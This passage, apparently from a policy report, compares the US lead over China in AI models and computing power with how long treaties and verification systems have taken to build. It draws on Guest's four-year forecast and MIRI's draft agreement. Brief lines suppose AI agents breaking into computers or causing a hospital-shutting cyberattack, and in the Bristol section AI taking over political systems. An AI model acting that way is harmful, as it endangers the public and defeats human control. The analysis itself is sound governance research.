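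| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 |

The four-month figure is a low estimate of the lag, because Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scoring. If Epoch simply required a higher score, the lag would be six months. The average gap between the best closed and open-weight models was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

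AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber skills for most of 2025, so a lag of 4 to 7 months meant the gap had narrowed. Epoch's October figure could mean that the gap has stopped narrowing, but AISI and Epoch use different tests.

The open-weight lag and the Chinese lag could diverge. Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only as an online service. If more Chinese companies did the same, the open-weight lag would grow even if China were catching up. An American company could also release an open-weight model better than any Chinese one, which would give China a capability it had not built.

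### Computing power and chips

The American lead in hardware is much larger, but it's harder to express in months. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip at 2 petaFLOPS (a measure of calculations per second) at its lowest precision, against 50 for Nvidia's Rubin when running models. The Huawei chip has half of Rubin's memory and reads it at about a fifth of the speed. To convert this gap into months, an analyst would need to know when Nvidia first sold a chip as good as Huawei's and how many chips each side can produce, because China could partly make up for weaker chips by making more of them.

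A large advantage in computing power has not produced an equally large lead in model performance. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. A follower can use less computation because it learns from what the leader has done, sometimes very directly.

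### What lengthens or shortens a lead

One direct way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers generated by a more capable one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from its own changes to the model's design.

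American companies now try to block distillation. On 19 November the US Commerce Department also began requiring licences to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that both measures are delaying Chinese models. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not do so until 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. The article relies on anonymous sources, and companies that want the rule relaxed have a reason to stress the damage.

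Suppose each release brings a follower within four months of the leader, and its lag then grows by a month every month until the next release. With a release every six months, the lag runs from four months to ten and averages seven. If the interval doubled to a year, the lag would run from four months to sixteen and average ten. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller, because other companies would release models in between. Moonshot is also looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. According to The Business Times, the Chinese gains on LiveBench raise questions about how useful export controls are, though one public benchmark is weak evidence on that point.

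Secrecy can lengthen a lead, because rivals cannot distil a model they have no access to, but it also makes the lead harder to measure. Epoch notes that the leading closed developers do not always release their best models, and its table lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematicians that has no score. The true American lead may therefore be longer than the published figures suggest, or shorter, because Chinese laboratories can also keep models private. A lead that rivals do not know about is of little use in bargaining, as was the case with the F-117 in its early years.

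Publishing methods shortens leads. When Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes a model, every other developer can study and build on it. Developers can also imitate an idea quickly once others have shown that it works. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it took more than a year for an open-weight model to match GPT-4, but the first capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

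Theft, which Aschenbrenner warned about, would be the fastest way to end a lead in models. But a thief that didn't also steal the methods would fall behind again when the leader released its next model.

### When the same lag means a larger gap

A rival that stays six months behind always has what the leader had six months ago. The gap in capability is whatever the leader gained in those six months, or roughly

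**gap in capability ≈ rate of progress × lag**

A six-month lag leaves the rival 6 points behind if the leader gains 1 point a month, and 12 points behind if progress speeds up to 2 points a month. AI-assisted research could cause such a speed-up. The leader would get each new research tool first and do six months of faster work before the rival had an equivalent. If the rival also lacked the chips to run its tools on a large scale, the lag would grow beyond six months.

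Evidence that this is happening is mixed. On Epoch's index, progress from GPT-4 in March 2023 to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 averaged about 10 points a year. From o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro a year later, it averaged about 12, but the difference is too small to mean much given the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's average gap between closed and open-weight models was 7 points in October 2025 and 8 in May 2026, but its scores changed between those dates. In October it said o3 and GPT-5 were 7 points apart, while in the May table they are less than 3 points apart.

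The effect is clearer in cyber skills. AISI measured a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025, but two American models released in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had seen. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best American model of February and scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, while Mythos Preview scored 57%. Two months of American progress had therefore more than doubled the score. A single jump in one skill doesn't show steady acceleration, and AISI says it cannot predict from its results whether open-weight models will repeat the jump.

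A wider gap would strengthen an offer based on military superiority, because the rival would be further behind at any given time. It would do less to strengthen an offer of access to a particular system, because a rival six months behind could still build that system in six months.

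## How fast governments have moved on AI, and how long verification takes to build

Chinese AI models were about six to eight months behind American ones in early 2026. The only AI agreements governments have reached that quickly are brief statements and plans to keep talking, none of which limits what a country may build. Longer texts have taken years.

| Agreement | Counted from | Text | Months | What it asks for |
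|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | September 2019, a committee is set up to study a treaty | September 2024, opened for signature | 60 | Uses of AI consistent with human rights |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | November 2013, on the agenda of a UN weapons convention | None, due by 2028 | 156 so far | Nothing yet |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | September 2024, promised in a UN declaration | August 2025, General Assembly resolution | 11 | Reports and meetings |
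| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | May 2024, first AI talks | November 2024 | 6 | Human control over nuclear use |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | May 2026, agreement to hold a dialogue | September 2026 | 4 | Talks, and warnings of serious incidents |
| White House accord with six companies | September 2026, a call for outside evaluators | September 2026 | Under 1 | Voluntary controls and audits |

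### Agreements among many states

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, wrote the first binding treaty on AI. Drafting began in April 2022. Governments adopted the text in May 2024, and it opened for signature that September, 29 months after drafting began.

The Council's treaty is a framework convention with modest requirements. Parties must keep their public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address risks from private companies, but each chooses how. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties can exempt national security. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, while China took no part in drafting it. The treaty takes effect about three months after five states, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

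The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without direct human control, have lasted much longer. They are held under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties first met on the subject in May 2014. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Before its review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

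Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, diplomats told reporters, and the last session ran past four in the morning (The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026)). The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026 (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). If the experts take the full two years, the first text will appear more than 14 years after the first meeting.

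Drafting a rule on autonomous weapons is difficult, but most of that time has passed because some states do not want a binding one. Supporters could bypass the consensus rule, as Canada did with landmines. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. A treaty negotiated outside the consensus rule would probably be quicker to conclude but would probably lack the United States and Russia. The consensus rule matters less for an AI settlement, because two governments could agree without persuading 126 others. But the United States is among the governments that have resisted binding limits on military AI.

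The United Nations moved faster when it set up AI bodies that cannot require governments to do anything. In September 2024, governments promised in the Global Digital Compact, a UN declaration, to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on governing it. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 and set the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. The panel has 40 experts who summarise research without prescribing policy. It could still be useful later, since a shared scientific assessment helped the ozone negotiators before they had agreed on any limits.

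### Washington and Beijing since 2024

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records that technology officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, while the Chinese side came from the foreign ministry department that handles North America. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give up anything it was known to want, and the statement did not provide for inspections. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed.

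Contact resumed in May 2026 at a summit in Beijing, where Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). When Xi visited Washington in September, they announced the dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported that it would meet by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry gave much the same account, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The White House announcement gave no date for the channel to start working and did not define an incident.

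Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could work, both governments would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Many break-ins would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

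On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the work had begun and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should not be allowed to act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

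This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is hard to tell how firm it is. No written statement released after the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that AI should always remain under human control but does not mention military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough. It adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

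Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would contain or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two presidents planned to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Thirty months passed between the Geneva meeting and the one in Shenzhen, as long as the whole SALT I negotiation. The comparison is a little unfair, because the officials in Geneva were exchanging views, not negotiating a treaty. But by the counting rule used for the treaties, formal talks on limiting AI have not started, which is a problem for anyone hoping for a quick settlement.

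Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. He said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Stalin was in a similar position in 1946, which gave him little reason to accept limits on nuclear weapons. McGuire still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks.

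The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 was much quicker. It came 17 days after Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, though it did not simply adopt his proposal. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary commitment to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. All the signatories were American, and none promised to stop in exchange for the same promise from a foreign rival. Still, the accord could give Washington some practice in auditing the companies that a treaty would cover.

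### What inspectors would have to check

A limit on AI development would need inspectors, unlike a promise to keep talking, and they might have to check chips, data centres and training runs. For a limit on chips, they would need to know how many advanced chips each country has, where they are, and whether anyone has tampered with them. For a rule on data centres, they would need to confirm the declared sites and look for secret ones. A limit on training runs is harder to verify, because inspectors would have to work out what the chips had been computing without seeing the company's secrets.

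Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined whether nuclear inspection offers a model for verifying AI treaties. He considered rules on AI training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, with compliance checked by mechanisms built into the chips. He drew on a scheme by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit in which a chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. Inspectors could later compare these records with what the developer had declared. They would also need to track chips from the factory, because they could not inspect a chip at an unknown site.

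More ambitious rules are harder to verify. One of Baker's examples is an agreement to stop training a model once its skill at cyberattacks reaches a set level. To enforce that, inspectors would need an agreed test and confidence that the developer had not hidden the model's ability. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no measurement that would reveal harmful behaviour in advance. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, inspectors could measure neutrons to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

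That objection applies most strongly to rules about what a model can do. Chips and data centres are physical objects that inspectors can count, so an agreement that limited only their number would be much easier to verify. It would miss improvements in software, though, so a country could keep to its quota of chips and still train a better model every few months.

### Baker's lessons from nuclear inspection

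Baker compared agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) missiles, and nuclear test bans. For each kind of agreement, the strongest inspection system in wide use has had no known major failure and has detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on facilities that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

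This record is encouraging, but it covers few attempts and counts only violations that somebody eventually discovered. The systems also had decades to improve, and each of the strongest followed a weaker one. For example, American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before they were allowed to check the more sensitive long-range ones.

Some steps in building verification took years. The first international inspection rules, in 1961, covered small research reactors, and they were extended to all of a member's declared nuclear material in the early 1970s. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 exposed a failure that caused wide alarm, but the IAEA's board took until 1997 to approve stronger inspection powers, the Additional Protocol, which each state then had to accept. Moving from intermediate-range to long-range missile inspections took 78 months, from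 the INF Treaty's entry into force in 1988 to START I's in 1994, although the Soviet collapse caused part of that delay.

Baker discusses three obstacles to inspecting AI and concludes that the main foreseeable ones could be reduced to a level that governments coped with in nuclear arms control.

The first is secrecy. Companies and armies would fear that inspectors were spies or saboteurs. But almost every state has disclosed where its civilian nuclear facilities are, and the superpowers even told each other where their missile bases were. If researchers could develop a way to inspect chips without exposing the data on them, the remaining worry would be having inspectors nearby, which states accepted at nuclear sites.

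The second is cost. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting large data centres would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear inspections, provided that ordinary consumer chips could not be used to get round the rules. The third is the lack of legal powers and precedents. To address this, he recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand.

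"Manageable" here means that some nuclear agreement once overcame a difficulty at least as great. It does not mean that the preparations would be quick, and Baker's executive summary gives no estimate of how many years they would take. His argument also depends on somebody making them. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments are not yet ready for arms control on AI, and discuss measures that build confidence by sharing information without setting limits. These would be a weaker start than Baker's, but governments could agree on them much faster.

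### What can start before an agreement

A government can do the research without its rival's consent. It can design an inspection method that protects secrets, pay people to try to defeat it, and test it in its own data centres. It can also require companies to report their large chip purchases and training runs, and teach staff to read the reports. Triolo thinks the incident channel needs domestic reporting rules. Those rules would be a start, because the same offices could later receive an inspectorate's questions. The channel itself would not verify anything, because neither country could check whether the other had reported everything.

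Other parts of verification need both governments to cooperate. Neither can send inspectors into the other's data centres or attach monitoring equipment there without permission. Each would also want to examine any equipment the other built, because it may suspect a listening device even if the builder believes the equipment protects secrets. The two governments could begin joint trials before they have a treaty, as the chemical weapons negotiators did with trial inspections.

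The chips already in use are a separate problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that designers need two years to put a reliable mechanism into new chips, and that the world's AI computing power doubles every year, with no old chips retired. The share of computing power that inspectors could monitor *t* years after the new chips went on sale would be

**share = 1 − 2^(−t)**

Half of the world's computing power would be covered one year after the new chips went on sale, or three years after the work began. About 88% would be covered after three years of sales, or five years after the work began. But the old chips would still be running, with as much computing power as the whole world had when the new ones went on sale, and a country could use its own older chips for secret training. To prevent that, governments would have to inspect the old chips in person, attach monitoring devices to them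 or agree to retire them. Faster growth in computing power would shrink the uncovered share sooner, but the number of old chips would stay the same.

Chinese chips make this harder, because a mechanism that existed only in American designs would miss a growing part of China's computing power. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own, though he thought the Chinese chips were "probably many years behind". Chinese manufacturers would have to adopt the mechanism too, or inspectors would need some other method.

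### Whether text or verification would take longer

If the agreement only required both countries to declare their largest data centres and report their chips, negotiating the text would probably take longer than setting up the verification. Satellites can already help find very large sites, and inspectors would be counting objects. The system would be incomplete, as early nuclear verification was, but inspectors could use it while engineers developed better methods.

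Building verification for a limit on what each side may train would probably take longer than negotiating the limit. The Council of Europe's convention and SALT I each took about two and a half years of talks, and two governments in a hurry might agree on a short text sooner. They could not speed up the replacement of chips in the same way, and they would first need a verification method that both trusted. Research done before the talks opened would shorten the wait for verification more than anything diplomats could do afterward.

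The two delays are also connected, as they were in the test ban and chemical weapons talks, where negotiators spent years on inspections. If the United States and China opened talks on a training limit before anyone had a trusted way to check it, they would probably spend much of their time working out how to check it, and an unverified promise would be the easiest agreement to sign.

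## Forecasts for an AI agreement set against the length of AI leads

Nobody has negotiated a limit on AI training yet, so estimates of how long one would take have to rely on other agreements and on judgement. In 2023 Oliver Guest of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that the United States and China would need about four years to sign one, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. He counted from a "risk awareness moment", when enough people fear extreme risks from AI for governments to consider extreme measures. The agreement, which he called CHARTS, would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI systems with harmful goals. Governments would check compliance through on-chip mechanisms and inspections, and would try to keep AI chips out of countries that had not joined.

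### How Guest reached four years

Guest first averaged the lengths of past negotiations in five reference classes, or sets of comparable cases.

| Reference class | Weight | Mean, in years | How he counted | Weight × mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements between Washington and Moscow on long-range nuclear weapons | 10% | 3.4 | Formal talks to signature | 0.34 |
| First agreements on the main categories of nuclear weapons (SALT I, INF, NPT) | 20% | 3.9 | Formal talks to signature | 0.78 |
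| Richer countries' nuclear safeguards agreements | 20% | 9.4 | Joining the NPT to entry into force | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | First written proposal to signature | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 | First written proposal to signature | 0.96 |
| **Weighted average** | 100% | | | **4.54** |

An early version of Guest's table listed the longest time in each class instead of the mean, and anyone who quotes it will overstate the means. Guest later corrected the table. The corrected means reproduce his 4.5-year average, so the mistake seems to have affected only the table.

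The safeguards agreements have one-fifth of the weight but account for two-fifths of the weighted average. Guest counted from the date a country joined the NPT until its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect, so the 9.4 years include ratification and any time before talks began. If this class is dropped and the other weights are scaled up to 100%, the average falls to about 3.3 years.

The class is arguably worth keeping, because CHARTS would depend on inspections and a leading state needs an agreement that is in force. But averaging it with times to signature mixes two different quantities, so the result measures neither of them.

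The last two classes use Simonelli's data, which start from the first written proposal, while Guest's nuclear classes start from formal talks. Counted from the first proposal, SALT I, the INF Treaty and the NPT took 100, 96 and 117 months, an average of 8.7 years, compared with 3.9 years in Guest's table. Dropping the safeguards class and counting these three treaties from the first proposal brings the overall average back up to 4.5 years. Guest acknowledged that leaving out progress made before formal talks was a limitation.

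Guest then adjusted the average for AI. He expected frightened governments to move faster than the ones in his reference classes, thought language models might help negotiators find compromises, and made a small allowance for work done in advance. But AI is somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons, governments seem to have made fewer agreements since the Cold War, and starting the clock before talks open adds some months. Together, these changes took only half a year off the average. Guest's main reason for caution was that even frightened governments might negotiate slowly, to keep their options open while they learned which safety measures worked.

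Guest pictured the possible durations as roughly lognormal, a skewed distribution with a long tail of slow outcomes. If the median is four years and 90% of outcomes fall between two and eight, the chance of signature within *t* years is

**P(t) = Φ[ln(t / 4) / 0.42]**

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 25% within three years, 5% within two, and less than 0.1% within one. The last figure is far too precise for a rough guess. Guest's intervals also usually show how far his own estimate might move after more research, so actual durations could vary more than this.

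The four-year forecast applies only if the two governments negotiate seriously, by which Guest meant talks that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first. He put the chance of such talks at about 40%, even after a risk awareness moment in both countries and a hard push by advocates. He multiplied a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would informally agree on what they wanted by a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. On these numbers, the chance of a signed agreement is about 20% within four years of the risk awareness moment and about 2% within two years.

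Guest thought it 70% likely that within six months of signature the agreement would be fully in force or countries would mostly be following it. SALT I and the INF Treaty took effect that quickly, but START I took 41 months. Governments sometimes comply before they have to, as the US Navy did after the Washington Naval Treaty. Guest had not studied how long it usually takes to set up verification.

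### The Bristol estimate

Guest left open whether four years would be soon enough. A follow-up from the Bristol AI Safety Centre, *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, puts the chance of having enough time at 40% or more.

The Bristol estimate combines several guesses. It puts the chance that policymakers were already having a risk awareness moment in 2023 at 44% for the United States and 57% for China (54% in the summary), and the chance of such a moment by 2026 at 60%. It then uses Guest's four years, although the writer first guessed one to two, and adds six to twelve months for inspections to begin working.

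The deadline is the point at which CHARTS would stop being useful. The writer considered three ways this could happen. AI might stop needing large amounts of computing power, AI might take over political systems, or economies might come to depend on AI too heavily for governments to restrain it. The writer gave the last of these a 60–80% chance of happening before transformative AI, and guessed that it would happen about two years before. Transformative AI here means AI that raises world economic growth above 20% a year. The writer took its arrival date from a literature review with a median of 2045.

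With that median, a risk awareness moment in 2026 would lead to a signature in 2030 and working inspections by about 2031, twelve years before the 2043 deadline. If transformative AI arrived in 2033, the inspections would start just in time, and if it arrived in 2030, they would be three years late. The estimate therefore depends mostly on when transformative AI arrives. The writer doubted that it would come soon, but admitted that the report did not give the explanation this view needed. The writer reached the 40% as an overall judgement and did not calculate it from the separate guesses.

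The Bristol estimate also uses the arrival of transformative AI as its deadline, which could be decades away. A leading state may face a much shorter one, because a rival could match its current models within months.

### Newer forecasts and MIRI's timetable

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have estimated the chance of a US–China AI treaty without assuming a surge of concern. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* showed a 35% chance that both countries would sign one before 2030 and a 59% chance before 2035, based on only 19 forecasters. A separate Metaculus (2024) question stood at 19% for 2030 and 40% for 2040 in July 2025. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave a 16% chance that both countries would be party to such a treaty in 2030.

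A country can sign a treaty and never become a party to it, which may explain part of the gap between 35% and 16%. A treaty much weaker than CHARTS would also count in these questions, even one that only monitored AI development. All the forecasts predate the summits of 2026, which produced a dialogue and an incident channel. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote that nobody should expect the dialogue to produce a treaty. It wanted the two governments to use the session to start discussing how to slow AI development.

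Proposals for an agreement generally give more detail on what should happen after entry into force than on how long the talks would take. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a little less than developers used for some near-frontier models of 2025, and require approval for runs above 10²². It would also restrict research that makes AI more capable.

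Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find and list every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared facility. MIRI thinks locating large data centres would take days or weeks, but gathering the smaller clusters could take longer because there might be nowhere to put them. It isn't clear whether inspectors could reliably find clusters of about 1,000 chips. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. MIRI expects it to take another two to five years to develop remote monitoring that would work even if a state were secretly trying to defeat it.

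MIRI suggests six stages, starting with a joint declaration by the two leaders and ending with the safe development of superintelligence, but gives no dates for them. The two governments have already taken small steps that resemble the first two stages. They issued a statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024, and 22 months later, in September 2026, they announced the incident channel, which is similar to the secure line between officials in stage two. The stage in which they negotiate limits on training has not begun.

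### Which agreements fit which leads

The table compares three kinds of agreement with three kinds of lead. The times run from the start of formal talks to entry into force, and the low and high figures come from past agreements. The full treaties are the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, the bilateral accords are SALT I and the INF Treaty, and the interim freezes are the Iran accord and the SALT I Interim Agreement. The company lead is GPT-5's over Google and Anthropic, and the model lead is America's over China in the first half of 2026. Nobody has measured the computing lead in months, so the last column shows how long it would have to last.

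| Agreement | Months needed | Company lead, 3–6 months | National lead in models, 6–8 months | National lead in computing, probably years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full treaty | 55–205 | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits if the lead lasts more than 4½ years |
| Bilateral accord | 35–79 | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits if the lead lasts about 3 years or more |
| Interim freeze | 3–35 | Fits only at the fastest pace, with little or no time to spare | Fits only at the fastest pace | Fits at the fastest pace, and at the slowest if the lead lasts about 3 years |

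Only the interim freeze could fit within a lead in models, and it would have to be negotiated as quickly as the Iran accord. That accord took three months, but it built on an existing inspection system and earlier secret meetings. An AI freeze would also need the 120 days that MIRI allows for declaring and gathering chips. The total would be about seven months, roughly as long as the American lead, leaving no time to recognise the lead or pre-negotiate.

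The two-year lead Aschenbrenner hopes for would be long enough for a quick freeze, or for an accord as fast as New START (the successor to START I), which took 21 months. It would be almost a year too short for SALT I.

The computing lead gives negotiators much more time, and Washington could offer access to chips in return for limits. But a large advantage in computing has so far produced only a modest lead in models. China has ordered few of the chips it can already buy. This suggests that it would rather make its own than depend on American ones, which would make the offer less attractive.

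American companies have so far renewed their lead with each new model, but the table assumes that a lead runs out. If the companies kept doing so, the United States could still be six months ahead at the end of a three-year negotiation, with newer systems to offer as the talks went on. However, China could match any particular system within about eight months whether it signed or not, so it would lose little by refusing. The table applies most directly to the situation Aschenbrenner describes, in which one system gives its owner a decisive advantage. The leader could then bargain with that system only until the rival built its own.

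### Could the talks go faster?

Historical averages may be a poor guide to how long frightened governments would take to negotiate. The Partial Test Ban Treaty was in force within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. The Bristol writer's first guess of one to two years also assumed governments would hurry.

But the test ban was quick because the governments gave up on inspections, which an AI agreement would need. Even one year would be longer than the American lead in models. An agreement may also require both governments to be frightened of AI at about the same time. Guest thought that if American policymakers had a risk awareness moment, there was about a 70% chance that Chinese policymakers would have one within a year. Within that year, China could have matched the American models. Guest also thought one frightened government might be enough, because it could pay the other to join, though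 its bargaining position would be weak.

Language models could also speed up negotiations by drafting clauses, comparing versions and finding compromises that diplomats missed, and Guest made a medium-sized allowance for this. But drafting has seldom slowed talks down. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, had a full draft more than eight years before governments agreed on the text. AI might help more by designing verification methods, but each government would want its own experts to check any method the other side's AI proposed.

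AI tools that speed up the talks may also speed up the rival's research. Suppose they cut a 12-month negotiation to six months, and also cut the time China needs to catch up from eight months to four. The agreement would still come two months too late, instead of four. AI would help the leader reach an agreement in time only if it sped up diplomacy more than it sped up the rival's research.

Preparation is a more promising way to save time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, points out that the IAEA existed for more than a decade before the NPT. The NPT's negotiators could give inspections to a working organisation, and nothing similar exists for AI. MIRI lists steps governments could take now, including locating chips, developing on-chip monitoring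 and testing inspection methods. Guest also gave the highest priority to measures for monitoring computing power.

The US and China could also make a smaller preparation before their next meeting by matching their political and technical officials. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a mismatch between the two sides' officials stalled the 2024 Geneva meeting. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* gives a reason to start early. Only a handful of companies in each country train the most advanced models, so a rule written now could hold, but it would be harder to enforce with more developers.

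But preparation cannot make the other side willing to settle, and a rival can use the preparation time to catch up. Even if everything else took no time, the formal talks would have to finish within the six to eight months of the American lead in models. The test ban, SORT and the Iran accord were negotiated that quickly, but none was a first agreement between rivals that required a new inspection system.

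### Parity and obsolete texts

Rivals also reach agreements when neither is ahead, as they did in SALT I, and Goldstein and Salib would expect the same with AI. The table is consistent with this, because it shows only whether a leader could get an agreement while it still had a lead to bargain with, and a settlement on equal terms might come later.

MIRI proposes a nearly equal settlement, in which the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council and each would have a veto. MIRI does not expect the United States to use its lead to get better terms, so the deadline for an agreement is the arrival of superintelligence. That gives the two governments more time if superintelligence is still some years away.

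Even if the United States and China were level when they made a deal, they would face another deadline, because other countries could continue developing AI. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the two governments would have about 24 months to bring in or restrain everyone else. The landmine convention took 25 months from the opening of talks to entry into force, and the largest military powers did not join. The NPT took 55 months. By cutting off chip supplies, for instance, Washington and Beijing could put more pressure on holdouts than Canada could when it led the landmine effort.

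AI could also advance so quickly that an agreement's text is out of date before it takes effect. MIRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, if negotiators set a limit on computation on their first day and took 35 months, as SALT I did, a developer could by then use that limit to train a model that would originally have needed about 25 times as much. Negotiators could set the limit on the last day instead, but it would still become less effective after the agreement entered into force.

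A treaty can deal with this by letting an organisation change the limit. Under MIRI's draft, the director-general of the technical body could change it immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless approved by the council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Either country could therefore block a tighter limit after a month if it benefited from the looser one. Under the version on the book's website, a council of 15 would decide by majority if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours. No single country could then block a change, but neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a rule that lets the others outvote it.

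Negotiators could instead write a schedule into the treaty that lowered the limit by two-thirds each year unless both countries agreed to stop. A veto would then keep the limit falling. But a schedule works only if progress is steady, and MIRI notes that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of progress. Partly for this reason, MIRI also wants to restrict research, though this would make the agreement harder to negotiate and verify.
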